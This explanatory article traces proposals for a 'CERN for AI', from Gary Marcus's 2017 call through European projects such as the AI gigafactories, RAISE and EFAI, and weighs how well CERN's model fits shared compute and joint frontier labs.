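# Proposals for a "CERN for AI" and the debate over the comparison

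## What is CERN, and what did Gary Marcus and others want to copy from it?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed institution for artificial intelligence (AI) that several countries would fund together, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed the idea in 2017. Researchers, think tanks, company heads and politicians, including European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, have since used the name, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some want a public computing centre that lends capacity to outside researchers. Others want a laboratory where countries jointly build advanced AI models, or an institute that studies how to make such models reliable and hard to misuse.

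### How CERN works

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, dates from 1954. Its founders wanted to pool expertise and money for fundamental research "on a scale beyond the means of any single country", as Chatham House, the London policy institute, puts it. The costly item was the accelerator, a machine that collides particles at very high speeds so that physicists can study what comes out.

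The diplomacy took about four and a half years. In December 1949 a conference in Lausanne heard a proposal from the French physicist Louis de Broglie for a multinational laboratory. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi put a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, asking it to help form regional research laboratories. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in early 1952, and twelve went on to negotiate and ratify a convention. Konrad Seifert, in an informal history, gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who wanted to stop Europe's best physicists leaving for the United States and to keep the military out of their work. Seifert also thinks the United States wanted a laboratory without reactors to tie West Germany into Western Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences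 from about twenty hours of research, so the motives are less certain than the dates.

The convention limits CERN to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Darryl Wright starts from this phrase in a short study of whether CERN's mechanism could work for AI. The convention also rules out work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. These limits let countries that had recently been at war share a laboratory without much fear of arming or enriching one another.

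CERN's 25 member states pay for it, contributing 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026 by CERN's own figures. The governing Council approves a percentage scale that sets each state's share. Germany pays 20.4 per cent (252 million francs), the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6, which together make up 58 per cent of the total. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, or about two million francs. Ten associate members, including India and Brazil, contribute about 44 million more. Slovenia is the newest full member, and CERN (2025) announced its accession in June of that year.

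That money maintains a single site with a chain of accelerators, the largest of which is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring. Universities and national institutes, not CERN, employ most of the scientists who use the site. These institutions send them in teams, which build detectors, run experiments on the shared machine and publish what they find. According to a CERN brochure, this community numbers some 17,500 people of 110 nationalities.

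*The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, lists six attributes that CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credits for CERN's success. The first is the treaty, which gives the laboratory political legitimacy and steady money. Another is independence, since CERN takes only public funds and no company or single government controls it. CAIRNE also credits the Council, to which each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate. Decisions can be slow under this system. In May 2026, after several years of consultation among physicists, the Council asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on a larger accelerator. It hopes to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

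### Marcus's article of July 2017

Marcus first suggested a CERN for AI in public at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He was then a professor at New York University and had founded Geometric Intelligence, an AI start-up that Uber bought. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), dated 8 June, reports that he told the audience strong AI (AI with general human-like intelligence) was much further off than many people believed. The New York Times published his fuller argument at the end of July, and Asharq Al-Awsat republished the text.

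Marcus began with the limits of AI. Machines had mastered chess, Go and poker, but robots fell over while opening doors, and no machine could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader, a child of eleven or twelve. He blamed the dominant method, deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. He thought it was very good at "bottom-up" knowledge, such as which patterns of pixels make up a golden retriever, but "no use" for "top-down" knowledge, by which he meant a model of the world and how it works. His three-year-old daughter had worked out, without an example to follow or any trial and error, that she could leave a café chair backwards through the gap between the seat and the back, and he challenged any robot to do the same. He concluded that AI needed a new paradigm that put the two kinds of knowledge on an equal footing.

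Marcus argued that university labs were too small to produce one. His main example was machine reading, which called for advances in parsing sentences, linking their content to other knowledge and inferring what a text implies but does not state. Each of these was a lifetime's work for a single lab. Companies such as Google and Facebook had the resources, but quarterly reports pushed them towards narrow problems like placing advertisements and screening videos, and he thought such work "unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs".

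Marcus therefore envied CERN, whose physicists had thousands of colleagues, billions of dollars and "ambitious, tightly defined projects" such as the hunt for the Higgs boson, and shared their results with the world. OpenAI, by comparison, had about 50 staff at the time. Marcus called for an international mission to teach machines to read, and he thought it would be even better if it made AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few".

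The article ends there, with no budget, host country or list of members. Marcus borrowed CERN's size, its habit of picking one well-defined goal and its openness. His argument doesn't involve the treaty, the scale of contributions, the exclusion of military work or a shared machine. The lack of a machine is an important difference, because physicists share CERN to use an accelerator they all need, whereas the reading project needed specialists from several fields to work on one problem for a long time. That makes it a joint research laboratory, and leaves open why it would have to be international.

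### The turn to safety and oversight

Marcus says his 2017 article met with little response. He continued to make the comparison, for instance in the 2021 Carnegie Council podcast episode *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, which discussed what AI research could learn from particle physics. Interest grew only in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to governments' attention, but by then Marcus wanted something else done first.

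In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel called in The Economist for an International Agency for AI, a neutral non-profit body in which governments, companies and academics would look for both rules and technical solutions. On 16 May he testified to the United States Senate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators at the same hearing that he supported the idea of a global body. Four weeks later, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) answered the senators' follow-up questions. It proposed a national AI agency, a global one to coordinate policy, audits of systems already in use, and a review before large-scale release, like the American drug regulator's, in which companies would have to make a case that their system is safe. In the replies, which don't mention CERN, he also asked for public research money for AI that could reason about human values, a task he thought current generative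 systems were ill-suited to.

Marcus returned to the comparison in a June 2023 essay, *Two models of AI oversight*. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had just called for a CERN for AI and for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't run a joint laboratory like CERN. Marcus welcomed both proposals but spent most of the essay on a fear that neither would resolve: regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to protect their own position.

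Marcus restated the idea most clearly in his essay of 26 October 2023, *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, where he counted himself among those who "continue to favor a CERN for AI safety". He applied nearly the same reasoning to safety that he had earlier applied to reading, arguing that some problems are too complex for individual labs and not profitable enough for large companies. He remembered his 2017 focus as medicine, but the 2017 article proposed a mission focused on reading and mentioned medicine only as something that better AI might later advance. He may have been thinking of the Geneva talk.

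Marcus has continued to discuss the idea since then. GCSP listed him as a speaker at a debate on possible designs for a CERN for AI. But his public emphasis has stayed on oversight, as in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (September 2026).

### What became of the 2017 premises

The technical half of the 2017 article has not held up well. Marcus wanted a public mission because he expected that companies would not teach machines to read and that deep learning could not do it. Companies have since done it with deep learning. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and the labs improved them largely by using more data, more computing time and bigger networks. The networks acquired parsing, knowledge representation and inference together during training, so nobody had to solve each problem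 separately and then combine the solutions.

Recent results in mathematics suggest how far AI has moved beyond a sixth-grade level. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, responds to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Koukoulopoulos also describes how Julia Stadlmann worked for two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to a record on gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts then surpassed that result within days. Such work requires a system to follow long, dense technical arguments.

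A defender of the article could answer that Marcus had asked for a combination of approaches, and that the strongest research systems are no longer pure deep learning because they also run code and use search engines. This argument has some merit for research, but it does little to support the claim about reading, which the networks do well without such tools.

Marcus also misjudged what companies would want to build, because machines that read turned out to be a commercial product. He was right about university labs, and the gap between them and companies has grown since. OpenAI obtained the Navier–Stokes result with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than its best public model, so an outside mathematician could not have used it.

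The article's remaining argument, about who owns the technology, is sound. Koukoulopoulos objects that a few researchers whom the companies employ or select get tools that nobody else has, and that competition rewards speed over human understanding. He also argues that scientists need firm guarantees that the unpublished ideas they type into a company's system will not resurface in its results, because even the possibility of reuse damages trust. These are good reasons for public access to strong AI, but they do not show that a public laboratory could have built the model.

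Marcus also wanted AI that people could trust, and he had wanted it since before 2017. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, while he still ran his start-up, he proposed testing machine reading by whether a system could summarise an article "in a way that you trust". It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of adding this requirement only after machines had met an earlier one. In October 2023 he complained that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts or keep to its rules when users tried to get around them. Models have become far more accurate since then, but developers still offer no such guarantee.

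His argument from there to a public safety project is weaker. It assumes that companies will neglect unprofitable work, as he had earlier assumed about reading. But customers also pay for reliability, which gives companies a commercial interest in safe products. A case for a joint safety institute therefore has to name the research that companies leave undone despite that interest. The 2023 essay says only that their efforts so far had not "yielded all that much".

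### Three institutions under one name

Marcus had left the design open, and others filled it in differently. In 2026 the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the "CERN for AI" label. Their aims included providing a public counterweight to commercial labs, testing models for safety, securing computing power for Europe, and jointly building the most advanced models. Some of these are motives and some are activities, and one motive can lead to several institutions. For example, a government that wants independence from American companies might buy chips for its universities or found a lab. The proposals fall into three groups based on what the institution would do day to day.

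The first is a shared facility for compute, the chips and computing time that AI needs. It is the oldest variant after Marcus's. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, has campaigned since 2018 for what CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure", along with research and early-stage development built on it. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network has also used the comparison, as GCSP notes. This variant is the closest to how CERN works day to day, with visiting teams bringing their own questions to a machine that none of them could afford.

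A joint frontier lab would itself build frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, goes further and defines a CERN for AI as one facility that would centralise the training of frontier models. It would operate alongside an inspectorate, and only countries that accepted verifiable limits on their use of compute could import large numbers of chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a plan for a European institution to build AI that people can trust. The plan takes its name and ambition from CERN, but much of its structure from ARPA, the American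 defence research agency.

The third kind, a joint safety institute, would research how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse, and would publish its research. Marcus has favoured this kind since 2023, and Chatham House has asked whether CERN's model could give such work a setting removed from politics. Unlike an IAEA-style body, the institute would have no power to inspect anyone.

In practice these categories overlap. Koukoulopoulos wants free basic access for every researcher and an application process for larger projects, as at a compute facility, but he also wants publicly funded frontier systems, which someone would have to build or license. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is even harder to place. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if all the other large companies agreed to one. He said he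 thought so, and added that his dream had always been for the field to collaborate scientifically as human-level AI drew near. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) puts this answer under "A CERN for AI", but it is not clear from his reply whether he meant a laboratory that builds such systems or one that studies their safety. Wright likewise complained that it was often unclear whether the proposals of 2023 were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

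## What has Europe proposed, and what has it set up?

### One site or many, 2018 to 2024

European AI researchers put forward two plans in 2018. CLAIRE proposed a network of research centres around a central hub, which it compared with CERN. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began with an open letter by machine-learning researchers who feared losing their best colleagues to American companies. They modelled it on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a multi-site laboratory that governments fund jointly. ELLIS grew into a network of units inside existing universities and institutes.

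In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission proposed a "lighthouse" centre to coordinate Europe's scattered labs and attract investment and talent. Scientists disagreed, much as they had in 2018, over whether it should have one site or many. A single site would bring people and machines together and give politicians something visible to fund. It would also make countries compete to host it and draw researchers away from the universities that train their successors. That year the Commission put €50 million into four networks of existing labs, and it never built the centre.

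In 2021, after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, the German AI Association, an industry group, warned that Europe was becoming dependent on American models. Its chief executive, Jörg Bienert, told The Decoder that Europe needed a "CERN for AI".

In April 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended an institute spread across many sites, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), to supply scientists in every discipline with computing power, good data and expert help. Three months later Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. It was unclear how closely she meant to follow CERN, because the name resembles that of the European Research Council, which awards grants and runs no laboratories.

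### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made a much more specific proposal in a September 2024 report. It argued for a European institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI, and estimated the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, about eight times what CERN's members pay in a similar period. CERN spreads the cost of its accelerators over decades, whereas an AI lab has to buy most of its chips at the start and replace them within a few years.

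CFG followed this with an institutional blueprint in January 2025. The blueprint proposed tiers of membership, so that countries outside the EU could take part without all having the same rights. It also borrowed ARPA's practice of giving programme leaders money and wide discretion to back risky projects and drop the ones that fail, an approach very different from that of CERN's slow-moving Council.

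CFG's later *Frontier AI initiative* gives advice on several of these choices for a European lab. The think tank wants the lab to concentrate on models that people can interpret and control and that do not break down under stress. The lab would do security-sensitive and dual-use (civilian and military) research in-house and take its computing power from the gigafactories. Teams would mix nationalities and employers, as they do at CERN, and CFG thinks this would make it easier to move money and chips between projects. Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could join. The governing board would include technical and political members and would not need consensus to act.

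The security requirement is hard to reconcile with CERN's rules on open publication and civilian research, which helped its members trust one another. A lab that keeps dual-use research under strong security has to win its members' trust in another way, which may be why CFG put so much effort into governance.

### The gigafactories

Von der Leyen next used the comparison at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when she announced a fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres to be paid for with both public and private money. She called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and promised access for all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", according to the text of her speech on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

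The fund was to be €20 billion, part of a €200 billion investment drive called InvestAI. According to the European Commission (2025), it would finance four centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times as many as in the AI factories, the smaller public centres Europe was already setting up. The Commission also hopes that such a large and predictable buyer will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and eventually make them there.

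By December 2025 the plan had grown to four or five centres, and the European Investment Bank had joined as a partner. Euronews (2025) reported that private investors would provide around 70 per cent of the money, whereas CERN gets most of its budget from its member states. Private investors will want paying customers, so university groups' access to the machines will depend on how much capacity the public partners reserve for research.

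The formal call came on 30 July 2026, and by then the planned number had risen again, to seven (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Stan (2026) put the programme at €30 billion in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, with only about €1 billion committed, and noted that the chips would still be American. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives the public share as €10 billion, close to the split planned in 2025. That money would come from participating member states and from EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing undertaking. Eighteen countries had signed a joint procurement agreement, and up to four projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU in two phases. If seven centres shared the €30 billion equally, each would cost about €4.3 billion, and the maximum EU grant would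 cover around an eighth of that.

Together, the gigafactories would form a shared compute facility spread over several countries, but as of summer 2026 they are still at the bidding stage. So far, Europe has begun to build out only the 19 AI factories in this network.

### RAISE

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is the closest match to what the scientific advisers asked for in 2024. The European Commission described it in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 as a way to pool funding, computing power, data and talent. RAISE has two parts. "Science for AI" supports basic research on AI itself, particularly safe and secure frontier AI, and "AI in Science" helps other disciplines use AI.

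RAISE pays for networks of existing labs in fields such as materials science and biotechnology and connects them with computers and data. It has no central laboratory. The Commission planned to launch it at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 and 4 November 2025. It set aside €108 million for the pilot from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and up to €600 million for access to the AI factories and later the gigafactories, according to BABL AI's *EU Unveils Strategy to Lead in AI-Driven Science*. The pilot was under way by February 2026, when the Commission had a call open for "Science for AI" projects.

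Most of the planned money would buy computing time. The €108 million for research is about twice what the Commission gave the four networks in 2020, and the method is much the same. When the strategy appeared, the Commission had not yet worked out how RAISE would be governed.

### One name for two projects

"Frontier AI Initiative" is a confusing name, because officials and journalists have used it both for a Commission programme and for a planned laboratory.

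The programme comes from the Apply AI Strategy, in which the Commission committed to bringing companies and academics together, running competitions for open frontier models and giving the winners free time on EuroHPC supercomputers. The labs that the Commission gathers under RAISE are also meant to contribute. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) classes the programme as a coordination mechanism and an "enabling platform" for investment, which is a fair description of its work so far.

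Europe's most concrete product is a model that has not yet been built. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund a single project (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium will openly release a model that covers all 24 official EU languages. The Commission expects the model to perform at the forefront of AI worldwide, but the size requirement does not ensure that, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, the computing time used in training and its developers' methods.

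As part of the programme, the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* also invited developers, investors and researchers to a first meeting on 23 April 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and the Commission published their findings that July in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). They thought the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. Their most urgent needs were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it, but they also wanted more capital for growing companies and legal certainty about training data. They argued that private investment drives frontier AI everywhere, so Europe should first make itself attractive to investors. Only some of them also recommended public investment in risky research. The experts were therefore not asking for a CERN, although a lab devoted to such research would fit the minority's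 advice.

France, Germany and the Commission announced their joint laboratory around the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. CFG quotes their ambition to create the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". The founders wanted to offer competitive salaries, scientific freedom and unusual data, and to hand over successful projects once private capital could fund them. CFG liked the non-profit form because it would protect researchers from pressure to release products quickly.

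Blankertz (2025), an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, was far less impressed. *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* argues that the largest American companies shape what counts as important AI research, so Europe would strengthen their dominance by trying to catch up. It also points out that the most tangible result of Franco-German cooperation on show in Berlin was a text-editing tool, which she suspects most citizens would find more useful than a frontier model. Her first objection applies most strongly to a lab that copies the companies' methods, and the planners seem to have wanted something broader. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists their early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, AI for robots and other machines, and world models, which predict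 how an environment will change. American companies work on all of these too, so the priorities only partly address her objection.

*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January, citing an internal document, that 30 leading researchers supported the lab and that it was due to launch in late March. The lab had not launched by the end of that month.

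### EFAI

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. EFAI is very probably the lab announced in Berlin, slightly renamed. It has the same three sponsors, now joined by five more countries, and the same non-profit, public-private form. Its initials also fit "European Frontier AI". If it is the same lab, it started about eight months late.

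The founders' case for EFAI resembles the one Marcus made in 2017. In the French presidency's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), they describe research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than academic labs have. They want EFAI to look beyond large language models, practise open science, keep talented researchers in Europe and produce new companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* adds the aim of relying less on American and Chinese providers.

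The founders speak of starting with more than €1 billion. Private partners have made an initial commitment of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The communiqué names two of them: Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chip designer. European sovereignty thus depends in part on an American supplier from the start, though AMD gives the lab an alternative to Nvidia, which dominates the market.

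Governments would contribute mainly in kind. They plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so the yearly total equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, or roughly a ninth of one planned gigafactory. The figure doesn't account for how powerful the chips are, and an hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one. This contribution is still a plan, whereas the private partners have made a commitment.

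EFAI is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form in EU law for digital projects of at least three member states. The Commission has to approve it and has promised to move quickly. This route avoids negotiating and ratifying a treaty, which took CERN's founders years, but it offers less permanence than a treaty would. The private pledges also run for only five years. Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, is one of the scientists on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper.

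EFAI resembles the CFG plan in its aims and its mix of public and private backers, but it is starting with a small fraction of the money.

| | RAISE | AI gigafactories | EFAI | CFG plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Basic AI research and the use of AI in other sciences | Computing power for companies, researchers and public bodies | Open, long-term AI research beyond language models | Trustworthy general-purpose AI |
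| **Money** | €108 million for the pilot; up to €600 million for computing access | €30 billion planned, about €1 billion committed in July 2026 | More than €1 billion to start; 100 million GPU-hours a year planned | About €30–35 billion over three years |
| **Site** | Existing labs in networks | Up to seven centres | A dedicated lab using public computers in member countries | In-house teams for sensitive work, using gigafactory computers |
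| **Who decides** | The Commission, with governance still to be settled in October 2025 | EuroHPC and participating states, through a competitive call | A consortium of member states, subject to Commission approval | A board of technical and political members that does not need consensus |

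## Does the CERN model fit sharing compute and building advanced models?

CERN exists because of its accelerators. No country would pay for a 27-kilometre collider alone, no company wants one, and physicists who need collisions at those energies cannot get them anywhere else. Few of these conditions hold for AI chips. How much this difference matters depends on whether an institution lends out computing time or tries to build the best models itself.

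### Chips compared with a collider

Anyone with enough money can order AI chips. EFAI's founders say their lab needs resources "no single European country or company can assemble in isolation" (Élysée communiqué), but this is doubtful at the lab's present size. EFAI is starting with more than €1 billion, while the French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025 and runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The founders' claim would be much more convincing for a lab costing the €30–35 billion that CFG proposed.

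Chips also age quickly. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still feeds particles to the Large Hadron Collider. EuroHPC JU tells gigafactory bidders to expect a typical write-off period of five years for AI computing equipment. Governments that support a gigafactory will receive part of its capacity for the same five years, so their share will end at about the time the first chips are written off. Members of an AI institution would have to agree on large purchases repeatedly, and a government could leave or haggle each time. The short cycle would also let members recover from a poor choice of chips within a few years, whereas recovering from a poor choice of collider can take a generation.

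CERN's members lose no income by publishing their findings, because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold. A leading AI model can bring in billions, so the members of a joint frontier lab would have to agree on who may sell its models, and companies in their own countries would complain about a subsidised competitor.

CERN also has no private rival, whereas private companies lead in AI. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that between 2022 and mid-2026 the EU had roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 72 per cent.

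### Sharing compute

A shared compute facility can work despite most of these differences, because it has to give researchers more computing power than their universities can afford, not beat a competitor. Europe already does this on a modest scale. By January 2026, the machines that EuroHPC JU (2026) shares among researchers had 30,324 graphics chips, with about 27,100 more on the way. EuroHPC JU had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since the end of 2021, an average of about 62,000 per project. A node is one server, often with several chips. If every server had four AI chips, the average award would be enough to train a small language model from scratch.

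The comparison with CERN holds up best when academic groups use such allocations for work that companies have little reason to do or publish. These groups can train the same model many times, with one change to the data each time, to find out what causes a particular behaviour. They can also check whether a published result holds up, or study the inner workings of a large open model that will not fit on a university's machines. Smaller languages benefit too. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open European language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours across four EuroHPC supercomputers.

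One objection is that computing time, unlike a particle beam, is for sale. A government could give researchers money to rent chips from a cloud company instead of running its own data centre. This is probably better for small projects. The argument for ownership is stronger when projects need thousands of chips at once, or when commercial demand pushes up prices and academics are the first to be priced out. Tarkowski and Sieker also give a political reason for ownership in *European Public AI Policy Brief*. They want Europe to build computing capacity under its own control to support open-source AI, with public accountability and fair access.

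The case is weaker where governments expect shared machines to create an industry. The think tank interface calls subsidised computing a step in the right direction but doubts that it can produce commercial innovation alone. After the gigafactory announcement, the Centre for Future Generations noted that few European companies apart from Mistral had the experience or capacity to make full use of such a large site. Both objections concern the gigafactories as industrial policy and apply little to a research facility, whose users do not need to build companies like Mistral.

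### How far a frontier lab would have to go

A joint frontier lab does have to compete, and EFAI's planned computing power is far below what the largest companies have. Its 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running all year. By October 2025, Amazon alone had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips, more than 40 times as many, running in the cluster it built for the AI company Anthropic, and the largest companies have kept building in 2026. The ratio is rough because a Trainium2 is weaker than the best Nvidia chips, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

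The type of access also matters, because training a very large model takes thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks. Hours scattered across public machines in seven countries are useful for many medium-sized experiments but much less useful for one big run. If EuroHPC's shared machines supplied all of EFAI's hours, the lab would take about a fifth of their capacity, even counting the chips still to be installed in January 2026. Other researchers would then have less, unless the gigafactories or national machines made up the difference.

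CERN's member states are contributing roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested about that much every six days in 2025. Its capital investments that year came to about $91 billion, mostly for servers and data centres, and it told investors to expect about twice that in 2026. Not all of this was for building AI models, since the same data centres run Google's search engine and serve its cloud customers, but a public lab with CERN's budget still could not match it. Even under CFG's plan, the lab would spend around €10–12 billion a year, perhaps a seventh of what Alphabet invested in 2025.

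Supporters reply that a new design might need far less compute, and there is some recent evidence for this. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar or better quality, and reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train it. On these numbers, EFAI would have enough compute each year for about three training runs like Meta's or 35 like DeepSeek's. However, DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, which a new lab would also need compute for.

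But other labs can copy savings of this kind. DeepSeek published its methods, and companies with far more chips could use them to train something bigger. The same could happen to EFAI, which intends to practise open science. A design that works in a small model also has to be tested in a large one, which is expensive. EFAI's computing budget looks adequate for discovering a better approach but too small for staying ahead with it. This matters little if the aim is to advance the science, but it is a serious drawback if Europe wants its own supply of the strongest models.

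### Pay, speed and national shares

Unlike CERN, an AI lab would constantly have to compete for researchers with companies that have better equipment. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are rare, but one would equal more than half of the €160 million that EFAI's private partners have pledged per year. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, which is hard to do on public salary scales. EFAI should have more freedom to set salaries because it is a non-profit, and some scientists will accept less money if they can choose their problems and publish the results. The backing of 30 leading researchers in January suggests that there is interest, though supporting a lab is easier than leaving a job to join it.

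The gigafactories show how long European decisions can take. Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and eWeek expects winners in early 2027 and working sites within 18 months of the contracts, so the first would open in the second half of 2028. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 chips, about as many as a gigafactory is to have. On 30 November 2026 the EU's envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Such deadlines are guesses, but if he is right, the gigafactories will open too late to help Europe catch up.

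CFG proposes giving programme leaders the freedom they have at DARPA (formerly ARPA), which would help the lab work faster. But DARPA answers to one government, has no laboratories of its own and pays outside teams that already have staff and equipment. In a joint lab, a manager might stop a project in Paris or Warsaw that France or Poland had paid for. Member countries would have to agree in advance that they could be overruled, and keep to that agreement.

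Governments that pay for joint projects usually want work in return. The European Space Agency has a rule for this and places contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to its contribution. A rocket or a particle detector suits this arrangement because one country can build the magnets and another the electronics. An AI lab buys most of its expensive parts from American chip designers, so the members are left to compete over the site, the posts and the research topics. If every country gets part of the lab, the project loses the concentration of people and chips that was the reason for founding it.

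Kostanic counts 35 national language models in Europe, none of them competitive. Piotr Sankowski, who also advises EFAI, blames national silos. He was among the 59 founders and scientists who asked EU leaders in late November 2026 for flagship AI research institutions, more money and simpler rules. The 35 models are a good argument for pooling, but they also suggest that governments will build separately unless someone makes them pool.

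### The Human Brain Project

In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) names CERN and the Human Brain Project as existing collaborations on which the EU could model large-scale AI research. The Human Brain Project is closer in ambition to a joint frontier lab and had a much rougher history than CERN.

The project began in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years, around half of it from the EU. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss technical university EPFL, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. He expected this to help doctors understand brain diseases and engineers design new kinds of computers. Many neuroscientists thought the field knew far too little about the brain for a simulation to mean much.

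In the summer of 2014 the project's leaders removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from its core programme. More than 150 scientists then criticised the project's narrow approach and its management in an open letter to the Commission, and threatened a boycott. Hundreds more signed in the following weeks. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. It found that Markram sat on the bodies that were supposed to advise and supervise him, and that the leadership, and to some extent the Commission, had raised unrealistic expectations and damaged the project's scientific credibility. The partners replaced the three-man executive committee with a broader board and brought cognitive neuroscience back.

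The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It had not simulated a human brain, but it left a detailed brain atlas and EBRAINS, a platform of data and computing tools that neuroscientists across Europe can use.

The Human Brain Project was a network of well over a hundred institutions, so it is weak evidence of how a single well-equipped laboratory would perform. Its main mistake was to commit a whole field's flagship funding to one contested method. AI researchers disagree just as strongly about whether to enlarge today's language models or try something else, and a joint lab that committed everything to either approach could expect a similar revolt. CFG's proposal to back several risky projects and drop the failures would reduce this danger, provided that someone else supervises the people who choose the projects.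 The parts of the Human Brain Project that lasted were shared tools, which many groups could use regardless of their views on Markram's theory.

### The charge of rhetoric

On 21 June 2023, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak called for a CERN for AI, the Financial Times printed a letter headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric — don't be fooled". CLAIRE, though a long-standing supporter of the idea, includes the letter in its list of writings on the subject.

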